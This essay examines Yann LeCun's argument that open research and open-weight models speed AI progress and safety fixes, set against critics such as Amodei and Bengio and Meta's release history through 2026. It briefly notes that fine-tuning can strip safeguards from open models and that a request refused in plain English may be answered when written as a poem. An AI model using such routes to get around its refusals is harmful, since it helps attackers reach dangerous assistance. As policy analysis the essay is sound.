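# Yann LeCun's argument that open AI research speeds progress and safety fixes

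## Open research, open weights and LeCun's role at Meta

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that AI advances faster when researchers publish their work and companies let outsiders download their models. He also argues that openness makes AI safer, because more people can look for a system's faults and fix them.

In September 2023, LeCun combined the arguments about progress and safety in his statement to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023). He said that open sourcing lets more people test advanced systems for vulnerabilities, that an open community can then address those vulnerabilities publicly, and that AI developed this way "will progress faster, more reliably, and more securely". Critics answer that nobody can recall a model after strangers have copied it. Much of the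 disagreement is about what exactly a company has made open, and people on both sides use "open" to mean quite different things.

### What a developer can open

An AI model has papers, code, training data and weights, and its developer can publish any of these while keeping the rest private. Papers describe the method and the results. Code trains or runs the model. The training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. The weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model. Anyone with the weights, a program to run them and enough hardware has the model without having paid to train it.

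Open research means publishing methods, results and code so that others can check them and build on them. It doesn't have to include releasing a finished model. For example, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and other labs built their own from the description.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Fortune (2026) describes Meta's earlier models this way, saying that people could run them on their own equipment and fine-tune them (train them further for a new purpose) as they wished. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to the developer's service through an app or a programming interface (API).

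Outsiders can test a closed model only by studying its answers, and the developer may switch to a new version partway through the study. A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can examine its internal computation and repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. But nobody can read through a file of weights to find a bug, as a programmer can with source code, and without the training data it is often hard to tell where a fault came from.

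People who have a model's weights can also change the model, whereas users of a closed model can make only the adjustments its developer offers. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post from PyTorch, the project behind a widely used tool for building neural networks, announced support for fine-tuning Meta's newest open-weight model on the day the weights came out. People can use such tools to repair a fault in a model or to train away safeguards meant to stop it from helping with harm, such as trained refusals.

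A closed developer has more control over how people use its model. Every request passes through its service, so it can log and filter requests and ban accounts. A developer that has released weights can't see what happens on other people's machines. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can monitor that traffic, but a user who wants to avoid monitoring can download the weights and run the model on their own machine.

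When the developer of a closed model fixes a fault, it changes the model behind the service, and every user has the fix at once. It can also switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and copies of the old weights remain even if the developer takes them down. A safety fix requires someone to find and repair the fault, and then the repair has to reach the people running the model. LeCun's claim tends not to separate these two steps. Openness plausibly helps with the first, but the second is easier with a closed model.

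### LeCun and FAIR

LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, where he developed convolutional networks, a method of image recognition. He has taught at New York University since 2003 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2013 he joined Meta, then called Facebook, to create and lead the research lab FAIR, whose initials now stand for Fundamental AI Research.

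LeCun modelled FAIR on Bell Labs. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between LeCun and a senior Google executive, describes the approach as hiring the best people, giving them the means, pointing them in a good direction and getting out of their way. FAIR's researchers published papers much as academics do, often with the code, and PyTorch began there. Meta says it has open-sourced AI research and models for more than a decade, through FAIR and its product teams.

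LeCun directed FAIR until 2018 and then became chief AI scientist, setting research directions and advising the company on strategy. He could argue for releasing a model, but Meta, under its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided whether to release it and on what terms. LeCun told the senators that his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies". In the same testimony he often said "we" and "at Meta, we believe", so readers can easily mistake his views for company policy, or the company's later choices for a change in his views.

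### Llama and its licences

Llama is the family of large language models that made Meta the best-known American advocate of open weights. Researchers at FAIR built the first version, and a separate product group built its successors. These were the main releases (parameters are, for this purpose, the individual weights):

| Date | Release | What Meta released | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights of four models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, for researchers who applied | Non-commercial research only |
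| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights of models with up to 70 billion parameters, for general download | Commercial use allowed, except that very large companies need Meta's permission; no using the output to improve other language models |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, Meta's largest release until then | The large-company condition stays; developers may now train other models on the output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name |
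| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights of two models, Scout (109 billion parameters) and Maverick (400 billion); Meta previewed a larger one, Behemoth, without its weights | The large-company condition stays; no licence for companies based in the European Union or individuals living there |

The research-only terms Meta set for LLaMA in February 2023 lasted about a week in practice. In early March someone leaked the weights by posting a link to them on the message board 4chan, and from then on anyone could get them. Meta's licence still forbade commercial use, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it against people it had never approved. Meta first chose to release a Llama model to the public four months later, with Llama 2.

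Meta and LeCun call the Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term for software, rejects the label. Under its definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or restrict the purposes for which people use the software. Meta releases Llama under its own licences, such as the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which sets conditions for using, reproducing, distributing and modifying the model. Since Llama 2, the licences have required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of a release to ask Meta for separate permission, which Meta may refuse. This rule affects only a handful of firms, mostly Meta's largest competitors, but it is still discrimination under the definition. The licences also prohibit certain uses for everyone.

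The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the training code and detailed information about the training data. Meta has not published Llama's training data. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for Llama, because "open source" implies that Meta provides more than it does.

The "open source" label also has legal consequences. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, notes that Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

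### LeCun's departure and AMI Labs

LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. Smith (2025) observes in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that the timing coincided with Meta's turn towards more powerful language models under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. LeCun does not believe that scaling up language models will produce human-level intelligence. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, attributes his exit to this disagreement over what to build. Reading the departure as a protest against closed models would be a stretch.

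His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris and works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how a physical environment will change. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health-technology firm Nabla, is its chief executive. Meta did not plan to invest in AMI Labs, but Smith reported that the two companies intended to become partners.

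AMI Labs follows what Becher calls a dual-track model. It publishes research and contributes open-source tools, and it also develops products for commercial licence. This commits the company to open research but not to releasing the weights of every model it trains, and LeCun never said that every company should promise to do that.

### Meta's release policy in late 2026

Well before LeCun left Meta, Zuckerberg had allowed for the possibility of keeping some models closed. Fortune (2025) quotes his 2024 statement that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future". It also reports that he said on a podcast that year that a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly.

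In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, without releasing its weights. Meta used the model in its assistant and gave selected partners access through a private preview. Fortune judged this arrangement even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open-source later versions.

It began to do so on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model for personal computers. Hugging Face (2026), a platform where many developers share models, lists Glimmer at 30 billion parameters under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that is more permissive than any Llama model's. Users can download and alter Glimmer but do not get everything used to make it, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

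The manifesto in that title is an essay Zuckerberg published the same day, and its argument overlaps only partly with LeCun's. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he warned against a few companies, institutions or governments controlling advanced AI, and set out policies for keeping the United States ahead of China. These are claims about power, and they could be right even if openness didn't speed up research or help fix faults. Zuckerberg also promised some outside control over releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases meet them.

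Meta's autumn releases show how it divides its models between open and proprietary. On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October it released the two Muse Wonder models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the company's most capable. Meta offers them through its API and its coding product, Muse Code, and Kitson reports that it means to keep them proprietary. Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. That model is large and recent, but Meta had already surpassed it with Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

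It is still a serious release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The computers are expensive, but a small laboratory or a determined individual could buy them. Meta again uses its own licence, the Muse Model License, which has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and reports that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta ran the tests and set the thresholds itself, and had not yet published the full evaluation report on release day.

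The Star wrote in August that Llama, Meta's older model family, seemed to be heading for retirement, but Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site beside the Muse models.

In remarks that Kitson relays from Bloomberg, Wang said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Meta also gives safety as a reason for releasing the less advanced Muse Spark Open. Its announcement describes open-weight releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field", which is close to LeCun's own argument.

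LeCun told senators in his testimony that not every model can or should be open source, and that proprietary models also have a role. He did not say how a company should decide which models to keep closed.

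## LeCun's case for openness

LeCun usually makes his case a piece at a time, in testimony, interviews and speeches. Four claims recur:

1. Many contributors to a shared platform make progress faster, as LeCun told the Senate committee in September 2023.
2. More people testing a system find more of its faults, and an open community can then repair them. This also comes from the Senate testimony.
3. Fast, open progress keeps well-meaning users ahead of malicious ones, as he told TIME in an interview published in February 2024.
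4. Secrecy weakens research, because nobody outside can criticise unpublished work. He put this most fully in his 2026 conversation with James Manyika.

He also has a separate argument about power, which is that closed AI would let a few firms control the information people receive.

### Faster progress and the cost of secrecy

LeCun told the senators that one open model could serve as a standard for the whole industry, as the internet did in 1992, instead of dozens of companies each building their own. He later used Llama 2 as his example, saying in March 2024 that people had downloaded it millions of times and that thousands had offered ideas for improving it (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

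LeCun's better evidence concerns papers and code. In the conversation with Manyika, he credits much of AI's rapid progress to shared tools such as PyTorch and to the habit of publishing code, which lets researchers reproduce and extend each other's work. Preprints also speed up research. Other researchers had cited the transformer paper about 700 times before its conference presentation. This evidence supports open research more strongly than downloadable models.

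LeCun told Manyika that an unpublished advance isn't research, "because you can fool yourself". In industrial labs he had seen ideas rise through management and look amazing because nobody challenged them. He argued that scientists use better methods when they expect hostile reviewers, and that good scientists won't join a company that forbids them to discuss their work. Outsiders also show managers what they have overlooked, such as a tool that the whole industry uses except the company that wrote it. *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's report on his talk at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, lists discussion of restricting publications among his reasons for leaving Meta.

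Secretive companies have done very well, which is an obvious difficulty for LeCun's argument. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition that LeCun advises, complains that a small number of companies increasingly dominate the development of the most capable models. LeCun answers that publication matters most in basic research and less as work approaches a product. He thinks human-level AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs and that no small team will make them in secret. The success of closed language models doesn't refute this view, because it is a forecast about where the next ideas will come from.

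He has also said that secrets don't last. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he pointed out that others reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months without detailed information, and that engineers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. If that is right, secrecy offers less protection than its defenders hope, but other researchers also get the ideas soon enough that it harms the field less than LeCun suggests.

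### Finding faults, fixing them and the Linux precedent

In October 2023 LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which now has more than 1,800 signatories. They accepted that malicious actors can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous".

Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic asked LeCun in July 2025 whether there was any empirical evidence for this yet. LeCun gave two answers, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). First, he pointed to the history of open-source software, which he said is safer because more people look at it and fix its bugs faster. Second, he said academics have carried out many safety studies that depend on open models, since it is very hard to assess a system you can't run and modify yourself.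 Only the second answer is directly about AI, and it is evidence that openness helps people find faults. LeCun offered no example of a community then repairing them.

LeCun bases his argument about safety fixes on the history of software. The internet's infrastructure runs on open-source programs such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. His longest account of this history is his June 2026 keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week, and Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. In the late 1990s, LeCun said, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap standard hardware running open-source software had driven those products off the market. He expects the same in AI, because customers want systems that cost less, are more secure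 and can run locally.

This is a reasonable prediction about what people will adopt. Weights are easy to copy, and many firms can build on the same base. Much of the software around a model is also ordinary source code, so the precedent applies to it directly.

The comparison with open-source software fails when someone has to fix the model itself. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can point to the faulty lines, rewrite them and send the change to a maintainer, who reads it and decides whether to accept it. Thousands of strangers can work this way because most fixes are small and other people can check them.

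A fault in a model can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in plain English but answers it when the user writes it as a poem. The usual repair is more training, which shifts a great many weights slightly. Nobody can tell what else has changed in the model's behavior by comparing the old and new weights, so a reviewer has to test the model again, and the tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. If two people each fix a different fault, they can't combine their changes and count on both fixes still working. Developers can sometimes make a repair in ordinary code instead, such as a filter that screens requests, but someone running the model at home can leave the filter out.

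Having many testers should help with AI models much as it does with software, but many repairers help less because they can't easily check or combine each other's work.

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

The TIME interviewer asked LeCun how he could be sure that attackers wouldn't gain more than defenders from powerful open models. He replied that current systems only regurgitate public data, and cited a RAND Corporation study of bioweapons. For more powerful future systems, he said society could either keep the technology secret and hope that the wrong people never got it, or open it up so widely that progress was as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". He preferred the open approach, in which it would be "my good AI against your bad AI".

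A public release makes a model available to defenders and attackers at the same time. If both download it on the same day, faster progress speeds up both, and neither falls behind. LeCun therefore needs to explain why defenders gain more from the same model.

LeCun's case rests partly on his belief, which he shared with Fridman, that people are fundamentally good and that the bad ones won't have superior technology. Well-meaning users surely outnumber malicious ones, but that helps only if it protects the person under attack. An attacker can pick the weakest target and may need to succeed only once.

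LeCun's more specific reason is that everyone will have an AI assistant to screen what reaches them. If a hostile government builds a system to manipulate voters, he said, it will have to talk to their assistants first, and those will be at least as smart and will discard its messages like spam. This could work where an attack has to pass through something the defender controls, as a message does. It doesn't apply to a pathogen or to a break-in at a company with nobody watching its network.

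LeCun argued that the hard part of building a weapon is the practical skill, not the instructions, and that a language model wouldn't supply that skill. He said that even fifty experienced engineers with precise plans for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines before one worked. This is a reason to expect little harm from a release, but it doesn't show that defenders would gain more than attackers.

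LeCun also argues that the leading side can use new ideas faster. He told the senators that if the United States open sourced current tools, it could improve its models faster than adversaries could access and build on them. Thompson saw a contradiction between wanting the West to lead and letting China download Llama. LeCun answered that China has excellent scientists who wouldn't be far behind even in isolation, and might get ahead. He said that ideas would reach rivals anyway after a delay, and that closing research would slow the West down, which he compared to "shooting yourself in the foot". He also said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had learned from Llama, and that Western researchers had then learned from DeepSeek.

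This answer is good when applied to ideas and to a country with strong laboratories of its own, but much weaker when applied to model weights and small groups. A criminal gang can run a large model that somebody else has trained, even though it can't train one from a published paper.

Well-meaning users have more money, computing power and skill overall, but they have those advantages whether or not models are open. The simplest way to keep them ahead is to give them the better model first, which means withholding it from everyone else for a while. In 2026 Meta kept its strongest models to itself and released an earlier one, which fits LeCun's slogan better than releasing everything at once would. Openness helps some defenders whom a closed service can't, such as researchers who need to examine a model's internals or hospitals that can't send their data elsewhere. Whether these defenders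 gain more than attackers do is an empirical question.

LeCun told TIME that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, "the same way we have police or armies". The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which wouldn't exist in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that police in the United States have a legal monopoly on force, even though anyone can buy a gun and many people have extremely powerful weapons. The interviewer asked, "And that's going well?" LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI, and that the real question was whether there was a way for AI to go right.

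This reply concedes a lot. American police keep order through their numbers, the courts and the law, not by having better guns than everyone else, and many people still die. If the comparison holds, a society with widely available AI weapons might well survive, but that wouldn't make distributing them a safety measure.

### Who controls the information

LeCun told Fridman that he sees concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects AI assistants to replace search engines and mediate nearly everything people read. He argues that no assistant can be free of bias, because people disagree about what bias is. He concludes that people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press.

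Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can fine-tune an open one. LeCun's examples included a project, funded by a founder of the Indian company Infosys, to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages, and a former colleague's plan to give people in Senegal medical information in local languages.

None of this depends on openness making AI safer. If open release didn't get faults fixed any sooner, and attackers gained as much from it as defenders, openness would reduce safety. A reasonable person could still accept that, as democracies accept that a free press will print some harmful things. LeCun told TIME that the future had to be open source "if nothing else, for reasons of cultural diversity, democracy", so he evidently thinks those reasons are enough by themselves.

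LeCun's case for openness as a source of diversity depends on his view that the dangers are modest, since a serious chance of catastrophe could outweigh a more diverse supply of information. Governments could also try to promote diversity through competition law or rules that let users choose between closed assistants. LeCun told the UN that open platforms were the only way to get diversity, but he didn't compare them with these alternatives.

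Two of LeCun's own forecasts complicate his case for openness. He said in the keynote that people "will just use the best system that's around", so open models can protect diversity only if they roughly match the best closed ones. That pressures developers to release their most capable models, which are also the riskiest. He also told Thompson that he expects one or two open platforms to dominate, as Linux does. Whoever trains those platforms would have a lot of influence over every assistant built on them.

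LeCun is trying to deal with this through Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026 with him as its chief science adviser. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), he says of today's open-weight models: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." Under the plan, partners start from a shared base model, and each trains it further with its own data and computers. They send back the changed weights but not the data. The project combines the changes into a better base model and sends it out again, and any partner can make a version it fully owns. LeCun said at the UN that he had tried to get Meta's leadership to play a major part in the idea, but that it "didn't quite fly".

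The partners announced a first result on 1 September 2026. Organisations in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned models together by exchanging only weights. With the same total amount of training, merging half as often made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Countries have very unequal hardware, so the project will need to solve this problem before they can contribute on roughly equal terms.

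The worst result for LeCun's argument was that further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. LeCun is counting on this kind of adaptation to give each community its own assistant. The finding also shows why repairing weights is difficult, since a change can look successful on one test and leave the model's behaviour much the same.

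The project's planners want to borrow some practices from open-source software. At their Paris meeting in May 2026, Dean Wampler of IBM discussed a versioned history of weight updates, review by maintainers and a way to roll back individual updates, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). This would be the closest thing to patching a model as people patch Linux. Reviewers would still have to test an update to judge it, and partners with their own versions would decide whether to adopt a corrected base model.

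Tapestry is still a long way from competing with closed models. The AI Alliance plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at a frontier model from summer 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

### From the Senate to the United Nations

LeCun qualified his early statements. He had acknowledged to the Senate that not every model should be open, and he told TIME that "future systems are a different story".

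In the second remark, LeCun conceded only that one of his reasons might not last. He had just argued that current models weren't smart enough to help anyone build a weapon, and he admitted that this could change. He then reached the same conclusion with a different argument, based on the race between good and bad AI. Earlier in the interview he had said that Meta's open approach would, to a first approximation, remain right even as AI neared human-level intelligence.

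He conceded more clearly to Manyika that one could, for safety or geopolitical reasons, set a higher threshold for publishing research, but that this would slow progress.

LeCun made no such exception in the UN keynote. He said that people had "very widely overstated" the dangers of cyberattacks and recipes for bioweapons. He likened limits on access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and called them "medieval obscurantism". His main arguments were now about sovereignty and culture. He reduced his claim about finding and fixing faults to a remark that open platforms are more secure, and he left out the race between good and bad AI. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, called the speech aggressive and politically charged.

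It was also a short speech to an audience that favours open source, so he may still hold the qualifications he left out. But he was making the same points elsewhere that month. At VivaTech he compared fears about security to early worries about email, and said "we" had fixed the spam and scams it brought. Filters catch most spam, but scams continue. He had told the printing-press story more fully to Fridman in 2024, when he added that the press also brought 200 years of religious conflict to Europe and was still worth having.

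In 2024, LeCun called the idea of AI causing human extinction preposterous. Forlini (2026) reported in October that LeCun was still unworried, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

But his account of what the models can do has changed. In 2024 he told TIME that they "can't invent new things". By June 2026 he conceded that they could, "a little bit", in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Breaking into computer systems is largely a coding problem, and an attacker can often check automatically whether an attack has worked. LeCun's exception therefore covers hacking, one of the two dangers he told the UN were overstated.

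## The critics' case: misuse and models that cannot be recalled

LeCun's critics object to releasing the weights of the most capable models, though few of them object to published research or small open models. After a release, the developer can't withdraw the weights, monitor what people do with them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. It can therefore do very little if it later learns that the model is dangerous.

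### What a developer gives up

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to its closed model, Claude. He described this loss of control to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, eight weeks before LeCun testified to the Intelligence Committee. Amodei said a company that runs its own model can respond to misuse by changing the model or cutting off the user, but after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands" (Hendrix, 2023).

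Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. Holding back a safe model delays its users by some months, whereas releasing a dangerous one is a mistake the developer can't undo. This is a reason to wait even when a release is probably safe, provided the developer can learn something by waiting. LeCun's complaint that restrictions slow progress still applies, because researchers and hospitals could have used the model in the meantime. Keeping weights closed doesn't guarantee safety either, because someone could steal them, as Amodei told the senators.

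Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that developers who can't see how people use a model can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. This admission carries some weight because the framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases its GLM models with open weights and has a strong commercial reason to play the problem down.

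The loss of monitoring also weakens LeCun's claim that openness helps find faults. The developer of a closed model sees the requests of people trying to misuse it and can learn from them which safeguards are failing. An open release brings in fault reports from outside researchers, but the developer no longer sees those requests, and attackers who find a weakness have no reason to report it.

Licence terms are a poor substitute for monitoring. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

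According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies have shown that malicious users can disable the safeguards of open-weight models, and evaluators still struggle to measure how well any safeguard would withstand real attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safeguards "relatively easy to remove". Most attackers wouldn't need to remove them themselves. As Tse and colleagues explain, one skilled team can do so and publish the altered model for anyone to download.

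They add that modifying and running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Closed models have some of the same weaknesses. People trick them into giving harmful answers, and customers who fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards. But the developer can still monitor how the model is used and fix these weaknesses when it finds them.

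People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. This complicates LeCun's case, because he wants communities everywhere to fine-tune shared models for their own languages and values, and some of them could make their model less safe without knowing it.

### What the critics said in 2023

Amodei's testimony was milder than the argument people now associate with him. He said that open source is good in most sciences, that there was room for small and medium-sized open models, and that the risks of the models released so far were "relatively limited". He was worried about future models. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts and found that models could fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected that models could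 fill in all of them within two to three years.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024) records LeCun telling the committee that September that human-level intelligence was "still out of reach". He was probably right, but his point doesn't answer Amodei, because a model could give dangerous help in biology and still be unable to load a dishwasher, one of LeCun's examples of what machines couldn't do. LeCun's scepticism has held up better on timing. Amodei named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, but in July 2026 he was still writing about what "sufficiently capable" models may be able to do.

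Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, went further at the same July hearing. When senators asked about election disinformation, he warned that people could cheaply adapt a released model to write it. He said one immediate fix was to avoid releasing more large pre-trained models. Governments could bring this about because very few companies could train such models.

Bengio (2023) set out a more developed proposal in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. He recommended that only licensed people and organisations have access to models above a critical level of competence. This applied to source code as well as trained models, so it would restrict some open research, although he wanted AI safety research to be openly available. He shared LeCun's fear of concentrated power, so he wanted a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to be bound to spread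 the benefits, through public funding or public-interest objectives. That would help, but somebody would still have to choose the licensees, and LeCun objects to giving anyone that kind of control.

Bengio also repeated Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that openness is always right, but it is much less useful for judging any particular model, because language models, unlike bombs, have many peaceful uses. Bengio himself said that dangerous code was a tiny minority of open-source code.

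Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, a warning on the packet wouldn't free the company from liability. A licence that forbids harmful uses is rather like that warning.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, testified beside LeCun in September. He argued that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it first, and LeCun said he really liked the argument. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, then asked Ding whether open release would also help China's military and intelligence services. Ding agreed that openness helps basic architecture spread, as it had with the internet's protocols, but he was less convinced that it was the best model for specific, powerful systems. He preferred access through a developer's service,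 as with ChatGPT. He said researchers could "still play around with" ChatGPT while OpenAI, and potentially the government, set the rules, and he noted that Chinese developers could not use it.

Under Ding's compromise, outside researchers can still study how a model behaves but not its internal workings, and the developer decides what they may test.

### Whether a release adds anything new

Even if all this is right, a release does little harm when attackers could already do the same things without it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues turned this objection into a test in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For fraudulent emails, an assessor would ask how well criminals can already write them, how many of them existing filters catch, and how much worse an open model makes the problem once defenders have adapted. The answer is the marginal risk, the risk that the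 release adds.

LeCun was making a marginal-risk argument when he told TIME that models only regurgitated public data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. The agency also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act as they improved.

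I think the test is the right one, but assessors can easily misapply it, for example when they compare open models with closed ones. A closed model that refuses a dangerous request, from a company that can ban the person asking, isn't equivalent to a downloaded model that will comply. A new open model can therefore add risk even if it is less advanced than closed models, as the best open-weight models were by about a year in early 2026.

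The baseline also rises with each release, because the next developer compares its model with what people can already do. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. They also report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so claims of "no marginal risk" are often untested.

### The exchange of July 2026

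In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia organised an industry letter in their defence. Microsoft published the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and its signatories included Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. Their safety argument is close to LeCun's. They wrote that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They added that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

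The signatories also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control a model once they release it and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that prohibition was the wrong response.

Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter that they widen access and strengthen competition. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because the people likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition but wouldn't make anyone safer.

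In response to the letter, he denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had been more cautious, however. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and never quite claimed that defenders gain more.

Amodei's example was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but defending against it would take years even in the best case. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. This is a serious problem for the "my good AI against your bad AI" argument, because a defender's AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions.

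The signatories' example was cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find a flaw and sometimes send out a fix within hours. Both sides could be right about their own example, since a model that is safe to release on cybersecurity grounds might still be unsafe on biological ones. A general argument about openness can't settle either question. Amodei called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale.

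### LeCun's charge against Amodei

On 22 November 2026, LeCun responded on X to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his accusation that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", leaving Amodei in control. LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press to keep control of religious dogma.

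LeCun applies the printing-press comparison quite freely. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June he had used it against the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's closed models. The comparison partly answers the argument that released models cannot be recalled, since nobody could recall printed books either and few people now wish that rulers had stopped them. But a model, unlike a book, can do some of the work as well as inform its user.

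LeCun traced Amodei's behaviour to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when Amodei was a research executive there. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, saying that people might use the full one to produce deceptive text on a large scale. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news article on the dispute, reports a Cornell test in which readers rated the credibility of the model's writing at 6.72 out of 10 for a mid-sized version and 6.91 for the full one. Holding back the largest version therefore seems to have achieved little, and LeCun can fairly cite this as a danger that OpenAI overstated, though it doesn't show that Amodei wanted open models outlawed.

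His public statements suggest otherwise. In 2023 he told the senators that he wasn't sure he objected to the open models released by then, and in July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

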